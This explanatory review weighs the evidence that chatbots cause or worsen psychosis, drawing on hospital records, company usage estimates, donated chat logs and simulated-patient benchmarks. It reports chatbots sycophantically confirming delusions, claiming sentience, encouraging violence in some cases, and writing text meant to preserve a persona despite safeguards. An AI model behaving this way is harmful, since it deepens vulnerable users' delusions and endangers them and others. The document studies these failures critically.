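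If staff had learned about only one in five cases, the true number at Vanderbilt would be 140, or 0.065% of patients. The real proportion is unknown and probably differs between kinds of cases. A patient who believes that a chatbot is God is likely to mention it, but one who has used a chatbot to work out a theory about the neighbors may describe the theory without mentioning the chatbot. The search would miss more patients of the second kind, which may be another reason it found so few co-authors.

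The same gap means that some patients may be in the wrong Vanderbilt group. Twenty-eight patients had delusions about AI and no recorded chatbot use, but some of them may have used chatbots and never been asked about it. Even if all 28 had used chatbots and become worse as a result, the total would only double, to 56 patients or 0.026%. Any larger undercount would have to come from patients whose notes never mentioned AI.

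Raters can also count too many cases. They read a doctor's summary of a patient's account, sometimes given while the patient was still psychotic. If the doctor wrote that ChatGPT "fed" a delusion, the raters had little way to check, and three people who read the same sentence may agree and still be wrong. The rating system also hasn't been clinically validated, according to Psychiatric News. For example, nobody has yet shown that patients in the amplifier category recover faster than those in the object category after they stop using a chatbot.

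Agreement among raters could not establish cause, because the notes cannot show how the same patient would have fared without a chatbot. Lee reported that Sheffield acknowledged the study could not determine whether AI use causes or worsens psychosis, although the raters had selected the 28 patients because they thought AI use had likely worsened their psychosis. Her comment to Psychiatric News that generative AI "could worsen the psychosis" of people in its early stages is best read as a hypothesis that the records support.

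Hospitals could improve on both studies by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use, including when it began and how many hours a day it takes up. Researchers could then compare heavy users with similar patients who used chatbots little or never, and check whether heavy use began before the first symptoms. Hamilton Morrin has planned a review of patient records in the United Kingdom. The study by UCSF and Stanford will add chat logs to treatment records, which should make it easier to tell whether a chatbot amplified a patient's delusion or helped create it.

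## Company usage data and conversation logs

Hospital records contain only the chatbot use that patients mentioned and staff wrote down. Chatbot companies hold the conversations themselves, including those of people who never see a doctor. The Journal's main figure from company data was OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

### How OpenAI arrived at 0.07%

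OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. The estimate comes from an initial analysis of real traffic, reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post of 27 October that is mostly about making ChatGPT's replies safer. OpenAI had written detailed guides to what troubled conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. The guide to severe mental-health symptoms covered psychosis and mania, along with less serious signs such as isolated delusions.

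OpenAI did not explain how its system detected these signs, which weeks it had analyzed, or how many worrying messages it took for a user to be counted. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable.

The two percentages allow a rough estimate of how many flagged messages each flagged user sent. If the average user sends 28 messages a week and one flagged message is enough to count someone, flagged users would have sent an average of about four each. That is far fewer than the hundreds of messages that Sakata's patients exchanged with chatbots, although an average of four could include a few people who sent hundreds.

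More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project, and OpenAI reported that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. Two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time, so the agreement was only moderate. These ratings did not cover whether users were psychotic, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often clinicians agreed with its system about which users showed signs of illness.

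### From a percentage to 560,000 people

OpenAI published percentages, which news outlets converted into numbers of people. The technology site The Decoder wrote that about 560,000 people "could show psychotic symptoms" every week, based on 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. However, OpenAI's category also included mania.

Nobody examined the people in this count, so they can't be called patients. A message that looks psychotic may come from a novelist, or from a woman quoting her brother's texts to ask what is wrong with him. The count also misses people who are psychotic but don't mention their beliefs in the conversation, or whose delusion reads like an ordinary question about physics.

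The 560,000 figure is also not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. It could include a user who asked whether the neighbors could hear their thoughts, even if ChatGPT said no and suggested calling a doctor, which may have helped.

OpenAI's test results also cannot show how many of the estimated 560,000 received a bad reply. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in only 27% of test conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania. However, OpenAI deliberately built the test from cases that its models handled poorly, and it stated that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

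OpenAI's weekly figure was 0.07% of users. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 3.6%, or 52 times as high, if they were different people each week. OpenAI published nothing that would narrow this range.

There is no published trend either. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators had earlier looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. That makes it hard to tell whether signs of psychosis became more common when GPT-4o was at its most sycophantic in spring 2025.

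In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new rate for psychosis or mania. If the rate had stayed at 0.07%, user growth alone would have raised the number of people to 630,000. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a way to detect danger that builds up over several separate conversations. Delusions often develop this way, but the method covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

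### Comparison with the base rate

Some ChatGPT users would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia at about 1% in the general population. If ChatGPT's 800 million users have the same risk, about 8 million of them will have schizophrenia at some point in their lives. If 7% of those 8 million showed signs of psychosis to ChatGPT in a given week, they would account for the whole estimate of 560,000, even without users who have bipolar disorder or drug-induced psychosis.

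This check is crude because the 1% is a lifetime risk, many users are too young to have fallen ill yet, and most people with schizophrenia are not in an emergency in any given week. People with severe mental illness may also use ChatGPT more or less than others. Still, a rate of 0.07% could occur without chatbots causing psychosis.

The percentage is also not low enough to rule out chatbots as a cause of illness. If 500,000 people would have shown signs anyway and ChatGPT had triggered illness in another 60,000, OpenAI would have reported the same percentage. A proper comparison would need the share of people of the same ages, in the same countries, who are acutely psychotic or manic in a given week, measured by a method that detects the same signs as OpenAI's system.

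Milder delusional beliefs also complicate the comparison. Mehta and colleagues note that these are relatively common in the general population, and that clinically serious delusions differ mainly in how preoccupied, convinced and distressed the person is. A few typed messages may reveal the belief but not these differences.

### False alarms

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote that compares its system to a medical test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. The company had chosen to tolerate some false alarms so it would miss fewer real cases.

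A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 0.03% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. Among a million users, it catches 240 of the 300 who show signs and wrongly flags about 500 of the other 999,700. That makes about 740 flags, or 0.074% of users, which is close to OpenAI's figure. About two-thirds of those flags are false alarms, even though the detector is right about 99.95% of the people who show no signs.

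Other invented detectors could produce almost the same headline figure from very different populations:

| Hypothetical case, per million users | Truly show signs | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged | False alarms among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 300 | 240 | 500 | 740 (0.074%) | 68% |
| More true cases, fewer errors | 800 | 640 | 60 | 700 (0.070%) | 9% |
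| Many true cases, most of them missed | 2,000 | 600 | 100 | 700 (0.070%) | 14% |

OpenAI's 0.07% could therefore be more than double the true figure or about a third of it. Outsiders can't check unless the company publishes how many real cases its system misses and how many of its flags are wrong.

Psychiatrists could estimate the false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged conversations chosen at random. Reading all of them is probably impossible. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Missed cases are harder to count, because psychiatrists would have to look for them among the vast number of conversations that the system did not flag.

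### Ordinary conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied the chatbot's part in these conversations rather than the user's symptoms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Among other things, they rated conversations for "reality distortion potential", meaning that they could lead the user to false beliefs, as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion, such as belief in a government plot, or had supplied made-up information.

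AI models rated the conversations, which protected users' privacy and made it possible to rate so many. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

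Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In 0.048%, or about 720, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. Some users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of their new beliefs. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended.

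Sharma and colleagues looked for adopted false beliefs in moderate conversations as well as severe ones, so the 720 conversations in which they found them are not a subset of the 1,140 severe conversations. It would therefore be wrong to divide one figure by the other and conclude that nearly two-thirds of the severe conversations left someone with a false belief.

The 0.076% figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead. A person who had 20 such conversations in the week could count 20 times.

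Many of the misled users were probably not psychotic. The moderate and severe conversations were most often about what another person thought or felt. For example, Claude might assure a user that an absent partner was clearly a narcissist. Believing this may be unfair to the partner and bad for the relationship, but it is very different from having a delusion.

Some groups of severe conversations resembled the psychiatrists' cases. In one, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. These conversations typically lasted dozens of exchanges.

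These conversations fit the feedback loop that psychiatrists have proposed. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude's replies could distort a user's beliefs, and outright invention was rare. Most users sought confirmation and built on it, few tested their ideas against reality, and most of the conversations escalated. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower them. OpenAI had trained its withdrawn GPT-4o update partly on ratings of this kind.

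Conversations of this kind also became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

The accuracy checks were rather lenient. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, that counts "moderate" and "severe" ratings of the same conversation as agreement. This agreement rate therefore doesn't establish how many of the 1,140 conversations were truly severe. With 1.5 million mostly harmless conversations to search, a very small error rate could produce hundreds of false alarms. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the analysis would have missed users who acted on a false belief without mentioning it to Claude.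 Sharma and colleagues think their figure for adopted beliefs is probably too low, which is reasonable if there were few false alarms.

Because the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, they could not follow anyone from a first odd question to a fixed belief weeks later.

### Logs donated by people who were harmed

Researchers need a person's full chat log to follow that person for weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from the same 19 people as Mehta and colleagues.

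The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as expressing loneliness or claiming to be conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. When the researchers checked 560 of these classifications by hand, Gemini matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

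Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and one died by suicide.

Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy in most chatbot messages, though they give the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures may overstate how flattering the chatbots were, because the category includes simply restating what the user had said, which good therapists also do. Restatement appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages.

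Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They also went on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. These messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply absorbed may be more likely to receive them.

The researchers were especially concerned about users' violent thoughts, which appeared in 82 messages. According to one passage, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in a third of these cases. Another passage gives the figure as 17%, which may be a mistake, since 16.7% is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Even the lower figure is troubling, but it is based on a small number of messages from very few people.

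Those 82 messages also provide a rare measurement of false alarms. Gemini had flagged 133 messages as violent, and two researchers read them all and rejected 51, or 38%. They also rejected 12 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts. The people in this group had severe problems, so real cases should be much easier to find than in ordinary traffic. Moore and colleagues, who had trouble getting the software to tell role-play from sincere statements, recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about any percentage from such tools. That would include OpenAI's 0.07% if its system works in a similar way.

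The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they had no logs from contented heavy users for comparison. Chatbots may tell those users just as often that their ideas are historic, with no ill effect.

### Who introduced an idea

Someone who reads a whole log can often find where a belief first came up. One of the 19 people first used a chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. That belief grew out of the conversations, or at least took its form from them. The log of the 26-year-old UCSF patient, by contrast, suggests that she raised the idea of her brother's AI double herself.

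Often the user and the chatbot both contributed. Another participant asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, calling itself "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted the text into new conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot eventually wrote that the message had produced "emergent behavior". The user could then take this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot was responding to text they had written together.

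Large-scale coding cannot trace an idea in this way. Mehta and colleagues labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, but not which delusion. If a user wrote that ChatGPT was alive and the chatbot replied that the user was a prophet, both messages would receive the same label. The chatbot would appear to be echoing the user, and someone would have to read the conversation to notice that it had introduced a new idea.

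The labels were also uncertain. When the software marked a user's message as delusional, most human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Religious and joking remarks are particularly easy to misjudge. Mehta and colleagues warn against using their method to diagnose people or screen populations.

Conversation logs leave out information such as sleep and drug use, and careful reading cannot make up for that. Moore and colleagues also had no official diagnoses for their participants, and only four of the 19 gave their age and sex.

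### Matching logs to medical records

The planned study by UCSF and Stanford University would supply much of this missing information from patients' psychiatric histories and treatment records. Researchers could check whether a patient's delusions appeared in the log before or after the first symptoms a doctor recorded, and whether a change of medicine or a week without sleep came in between. The researchers had not yet started when UCSF announced the project.

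Karthik Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict an acute mental-health crisis. When those markers appear, companies could then restrict the user's access to the chatbot, or alert the parents if the user is a child.

A marker would have to be very specific to work on that scale. If one appeared in the logs of 90% of patients in crisis and 1% of other users, it would look excellent in a hospital study. But if three in every 10,000 users were in crisis, the marker would flag about 100 people for every three it correctly identified, and a company that acted on it would needlessly cut off or alarm nearly all of them. To discover this before deployment, the researchers would need logs from many heavy chatbot users who stay well, and a study of patients does not include them.

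## Tests of chatbots with simulated patients

A chat log records what one chatbot wrote to one person, so it cannot show how another model would have answered the same messages. To compare models, researchers write the patient's messages themselves and rate each model's replies. This also avoids the ethical problem of assigning people with early psychosis to a chatbot likely to encourage their delusions, which would expose them to the harm under study.

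Some simulated patients follow a fixed script, so every chatbot receives the same messages. Others are language models told to play a patient. They can react to each reply as a person would, but this means different chatbots receive different messages.

### Single messages to ChatGPT

Elaine Shen and colleagues, including the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis, used fixed messages in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which *JAMA Psychiatry* published on 25 March 2026. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might send to ChatGPT. These covered unusual or delusional ideas, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganized communication. Each had a matching control, an ordinary message of similar length and structure.

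The Washington Times (2026) described one pair of messages. In the psychotic message, a woman suspected that a clone had replaced her husband. In the control, a woman wanted to confront her husband about possible infidelity. ChatGPT sympathized with the woman in the control message, but offered to help the woman in the psychotic message "spot the clues".

On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers sent each of the 158 messages once to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the standard paid version; GPT-4o, which it had replaced; and the free version available without an account. Two clinicians, who did not know which version had written each reply, rated each of the 474 replies 0 (completely appropriate), 1 (somewhat appropriate) or 2 (completely inappropriate). When the clinicians disagreed, the researchers took the midpoint and rounded down, according to Shen and colleagues' published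 ratings (2025). This favored ChatGPT, because a reply rated 0 by one clinician and 1 by the other counted as completely appropriate.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. In separate analyses of each version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for controls with the free version, 14 times with GPT-4o and nine times with GPT-5 Auto. The main analysis combined the versions and gave lower odds ratios, about 26 for the free version and 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto.

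GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5 Auto and GPT-4o. With only 79 pairs of messages, they could have missed a moderate difference. The 95% confidence intervals ran from about 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto and from 6 to 37 for GPT-4o.

Some of the gap between psychotic and control messages probably arose because the psychotic ones were harder to answer well. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists four parts of a good reply to psychosis: recognizing it, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and pointing to help. A reply to an ordinary question about a marriage rarely needs all four. The study also gave each reply a single rating, so a reply that challenged a delusion but didn't suggest getting help could have scored the same as one that mildly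 encouraged the delusion.

### What "26 times more likely" means

Dolan (2026) reported the best-known result in the headline *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. Amandeep Jutla, a co-author of the study, used the same wording in the interview. But 26 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.

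The increase in the likelihood of a poor reply depends on how often the control messages got one. The table applies the free version's odds ratio of 25.84 to four hypothetical rates of poor replies to those messages.

| Control replies rated 1 or 2 | Odds for controls | Odds for psychotic messages | Psychotic-message replies rated 1 or 2 | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.26 | 21% | 21 |
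| 5% | 0.053 | 1.36 | 58% | 12 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 2.87 | 74% | 7 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 6.46 | 87% | 4 |

If more than about 4% of control replies were rated less than fully appropriate, a 26-fold increase in probability would exceed 100%. The word "inappropriately" is also too strong, because the figure includes replies that clinicians rated somewhat appropriate. This Month in Psychopharmacology's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations* correctly describes the result as 25.84-fold higher odds of a less appropriate rating.

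The Washington Times misreported 26 as the figure for ChatGPT overall and 43 as the figure for the free version, but both figures are for the free version. Psychiatric News Alert misreported GPT-5 Auto's odds ratio as "nine times the rate". These errors exaggerate the result, but it is worrying anyway. If 10% of the control replies fell short, about three-quarters of the free version's replies to psychotic messages did too.

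### SIM-VAIL

Jutla thought the study might underestimate the problem, because many people who became psychotic had very long conversations with ChatGPT. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of up to ten turns, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The system it used, SIM-VAIL, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 7 August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

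Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the patient. Its instructions combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six intents. The patient wanted confirmation of a belief, help with a risky action, reassurance, an emotional bond with the chatbot, agreement that nothing was wrong, or praise for an extreme mental state. In one psychosis profile, the patient trusted only the chatbot and sought a secret alliance with it.

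The researchers ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The simulated patient tried to provoke an unsafe reply and could end the conversation once it got one. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 clinical dimensions, such as validating harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and supporting risky actions.

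The chatbots scored worst for concerning behavior in conversations with simulated psychosis and mania, followed by depression and insecure attachment. They scored best with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The chatbots behaved significantly better when the simulated user had the same intents but was psychologically healthy, so the poor scores depended partly on the symptoms.

Scores generally worsened as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some deteriorated gradually, and others went wrong soon after the first turn. In a fourth group, the chatbot's behavior became concerning and then improved.

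Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one bad reply led to others. They took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale for concerning behavior, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in the unedited version. The improvement is small, but it supports the finding by Mehta and colleagues that a chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones. Because the researchers changed the reply themselves, a hidden cause such as a user's lack of sleep cannot explain the difference.

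Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score for concerning behavior, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had the worst score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

The comparison may have favored Sonnet 4.5 because it also played the patient and graded the individual turns, including its own. The researchers found that models tend to score their own replies more leniently than other models do. When GPT-5 played the patient and graded instead, Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, which was still better than GPT-5's 3.02. The two scores are not strictly comparable, though, because GPT-5 was tested with the original patient and grader.

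The results cannot show how often ordinary users encounter such behavior. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warned against using them to estimate this because the simulated patients deliberately provoked the chatbots.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Most of the models in SIM-VAIL, the *JAMA Psychiatry* study and earlier multi-turn tests have since been replaced. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models in 12-turn scenarios, and all of them did badly when a user disguised plans for a cult as questions about starting a commune or retreat. Later, Luke Nicholls and colleagues tested models at three points in a 116-turn conversation with a user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest and that the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

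*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real messages instead of a scripted patient. The researchers took 589 conversation excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported delusions and other psychological harm. The excerpts came from a collection of chat logs that Moore's team had analyzed earlier. At each user message, a newer model received the conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored the reply, then returned to the original conversation for the next message.

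The researchers scored 16 behaviors and classed four of them, including endorsing a delusion, as delusional. The table shows how often replies from some of the models contained delusional behavior.

| Model | Delusional behavior |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
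| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% |

These percentages do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers had picked conversation excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. The selection also helps explain why GPT-4o scored so much lower the second time, although it had written most of the original replies. When a reply is chosen for being unusually bad, the same model will often produce a better one on a second try. The original chatbots may also have had memories of earlier conversations or hidden instructions that the test left out. If those features made the replies worse, the test understates the risk of the products people use.

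GPT-5.4 is a large improvement on GPT-4o, but progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model with a low score for delusional behavior can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely endorsed delusions, but when a user expressed thoughts of suicide or violence, it discouraged them only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

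Longer conversations made some behaviors worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A model that looks fairly safe after 20 messages may therefore be less safe after several hundred.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, used machine-written patients to separate the effect of delusions from that of distress. They ran 16-turn conversations in matching pairs. Both patients in a pair became equally distressed and eventually mentioned harming themselves or others, but only one was delusional. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Four models that anyone can download went along with it in 41% to 61% of turns.

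Delusions also reduced the chance that a model would suggest getting help, by a factor of up to 4.5. One smaller model responded to self-harm with a safety message when the user was only distressed, but called the self-harm meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose. Telling models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve this. Having them check for delusions and then plan a suitable response worked better, though the weaker models were unreliable at spotting delusions.

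Luthra (2026) describes one of the most recent tests, a small one that mainly used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, posted on 12 November. The model could explain what was wrong with a delusional claim when given the claim alone, but affirmed the same claim during a conversation. When instructed to be honest, it pushed back, but within a few turns it agreed again. Luthra suspects that the model is influenced by its own earlier agreement, but has not tested this.

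### What counts as a good reply

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in late 2025. The imaginary user began with odd experiences, stress and poor sleep, and slowly became psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated how far each reply treated the messages as signs of a mental-health problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so consistently, even on day 30. GPT-5.1 Instant did so reliably by day 21. It offered plenty of comfort but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot, although the user's delusions were partly about AI. Claude Haiku 4.5, at the other extreme, began treating the user as ill on day 3 and advised stepping away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days.

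Sterna and colleagues also counted Haiku's response as a failure, calling it premature, but that is a matter of clinical judgment. A warning on day 3 might get someone into treatment early, or it might drive them to a more agreeable chatbot. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) points out that psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends abruptly, and warns against assuming that a chatbot can break off a conversation without doing harm. The script could not settle the question, because the imaginary user sent the same message on day 4 whatever the chatbot had written on day 3.

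### Machine-written patients and machine graders

Machine-written patients can respond to what the chatbot writes, but may not respond as a sick person would. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that the simulated user in Spiral-Bench, an earlier test, was told to be "open-minded, curious, and suggestible". A real user might be suspicious, lose interest or stop for the night.

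Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of messages from SIM-VAIL's simulated patients, and 80% of their ratings were "broadly plausible" or "reads as genuine". But each doctor saw one exchange at a time, so the ratings don't show whether the patients' illnesses developed realistically over ten turns.

In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 junior doctors and psychologists played patients in three scenarios with ChatGPT. They generally rated it above 8 out of 10, but found its replies less appropriate in the psychosis scenario. People who know the illness may play a patient more convincingly than a language model, but they could not carry out hundreds of long conversations.

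These tests are also too large to grade without machines. In SIM-VAIL, the correlation between the machine's ratings of individual replies and the doctors' was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between pairs of doctors. The machine was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors did not agree with one another very well. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed more closely with the machine about whole conversations, but he had helped design the test.

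In *Lost in Delusion*, human and machine ratings agreed well on whether a reply had confirmed a delusion or suggested help, but poorly on empathy. Grading errors could explain a gap of a few percentage points between models, but are unlikely to explain a large one, such as the gap between 5% and 60%.

Morrin notes that even the longest of these conversations are short compared with those of many patients. He also warns that developers may train their models on published test messages, which can raise scores without making the models safer for real users.

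These tests show that some chatbots endorse delusions, some far more than others. Because a simulated patient cannot become ill, the tests cannot establish that the replies would make a real person psychotic, or even more convinced of a delusion. Morrin adds that patients' messages are a poor guide to danger, because those at greatest risk sometimes say the least.

### Experiments with volunteers

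Researchers have to measure real people's beliefs to find out whether agreeable replies change them. Batista and Griffiths did so in their number-puzzle experiment, though the median participant spent only 5.4 minutes on it.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a highly sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one that novices used to solve problems. Participants rated their confidence in a series of statements before and afterward. The less sycophantic chatbot moved more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. The difference was statistically significant across 576 pairs of ratings, but each person supplied several pairs, so the evidence is weaker than if the ratings had come from 576 people. The result also suggests that a sycophantic chatbot can do harm by leaving in place a mistake that a less sycophantic one would have corrected.

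*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) extended this approach from beliefs to choices. Volunteers had an ordinary chat, a more sycophantic one or a control chat, and the researchers measured their decisions and how certain they were. The topics included voting, choosing a partner and disclosing information, which are closer than a number puzzle to what people discuss with chatbots.

The volunteers were assigned to their chatbots, so these experiments can show cause and effect, which case reports and hospital records cannot. But they measure a change in confidence or choice after a brief exchange, and nobody has shown that small gains in confidence add up to a delusion over weeks.

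Morrin proposes supervised experiments that would vary how sycophantic a chatbot is, then measure people's certainty, their openness to contrary evidence, their urge to keep chatting and their sleep that night. A trial could avoid adding to anyone's risk by giving some existing heavy users a less agreeable chatbot and leaving the rest with their usual one.

Detecting an effect on psychosis itself would take a very large trial. If one heavy user in 3,000 had a first episode each year, and the safer chatbot halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 140,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chatbot companies have enough users for this, but they would also need access to participants' medical records or some other way to learn who had become ill.

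## What doctors, companies and courts have done

Doctors have begun changing how they work without proof that chatbots cause psychosis. Schechner and Jargon reported in December 2025 that psychiatrists were adding questions about AI use to intake interviews with new patients. The questions are useful whether chatbot use contributes to psychosis or is only a symptom of it. If a chatbot is making someone's psychosis worse, the doctor can try to limit its use. If heavy use is only an early symptom, a sudden increase may warn of a coming episode.

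### What clinicians ask and advise

The most detailed proposal comes from Preda, in *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, a podcast about his October 2025 special report for Psychiatric News, which he edits. He used Google's NotebookLM to generate the dialogue and voices, then revised the result several times to remove invented content.

He recommends asking how many hours a day a patient spends with a chatbot, how long the longest unbroken session lasted, and how much of the use happens late at night. He also suggests asking what the patient uses the chatbot for and whether it has replaced friends or family. To check for delusions and danger, the clinician should ask whether the patient feels that they are talking to another being, and whether the chatbot has ever suggested something, or reinforced a belief, that could lead the patient to harm themselves or someone else.

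The question about late-night use may be the most valuable, because lost sleep can contribute to mania and psychosis whatever the chatbot writes.

Preda would admit patients to hospital if they are in immediate danger, pose a danger to others, or cannot care for themselves. He would have every patient with suspected "AI-induced psychosis" stop using the chatbot at once, alongside short-term medication and therapy that gently tests beliefs against reality. He notes that patients in case reports seemed to regain insight faster after stopping than people with other kinds of psychosis. This is weak evidence for stopping, because their treatment usually changed many other things at the same time. Preda calls the plan preliminary and wants researchers to test it.

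Telling a patient to stop abruptly could also backfire, because someone who regards a chatbot as their only friend may keep using it and stop telling the doctor. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas instead let their 19-year-old patient keep using a chatbot under supervision. Nobody has compared supervised use with an abrupt stop.

Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, advises clinicians to first validate the patient's experience. Patients may then start to rely on clinicians and family to make sense of what is happening, she told Psychiatric News. A psychiatrist can acknowledge that it is frightening to feel watched without agreeing that anyone is watching. Sycophantic chatbots often fail to make this distinction. This approach seems well suited to first-episode patients, who are still looking for an explanation. Sheffield also wants psychiatrists to check regularly on patients' relationship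 with AI, because it may be isolating them from other people.

Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues want mental-health services to prepare educational materials for patients and families and to train staff to ask about AI routinely, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. They also suggest that patients write a calming message to their future selves, to read if they can no longer make sense of the world.

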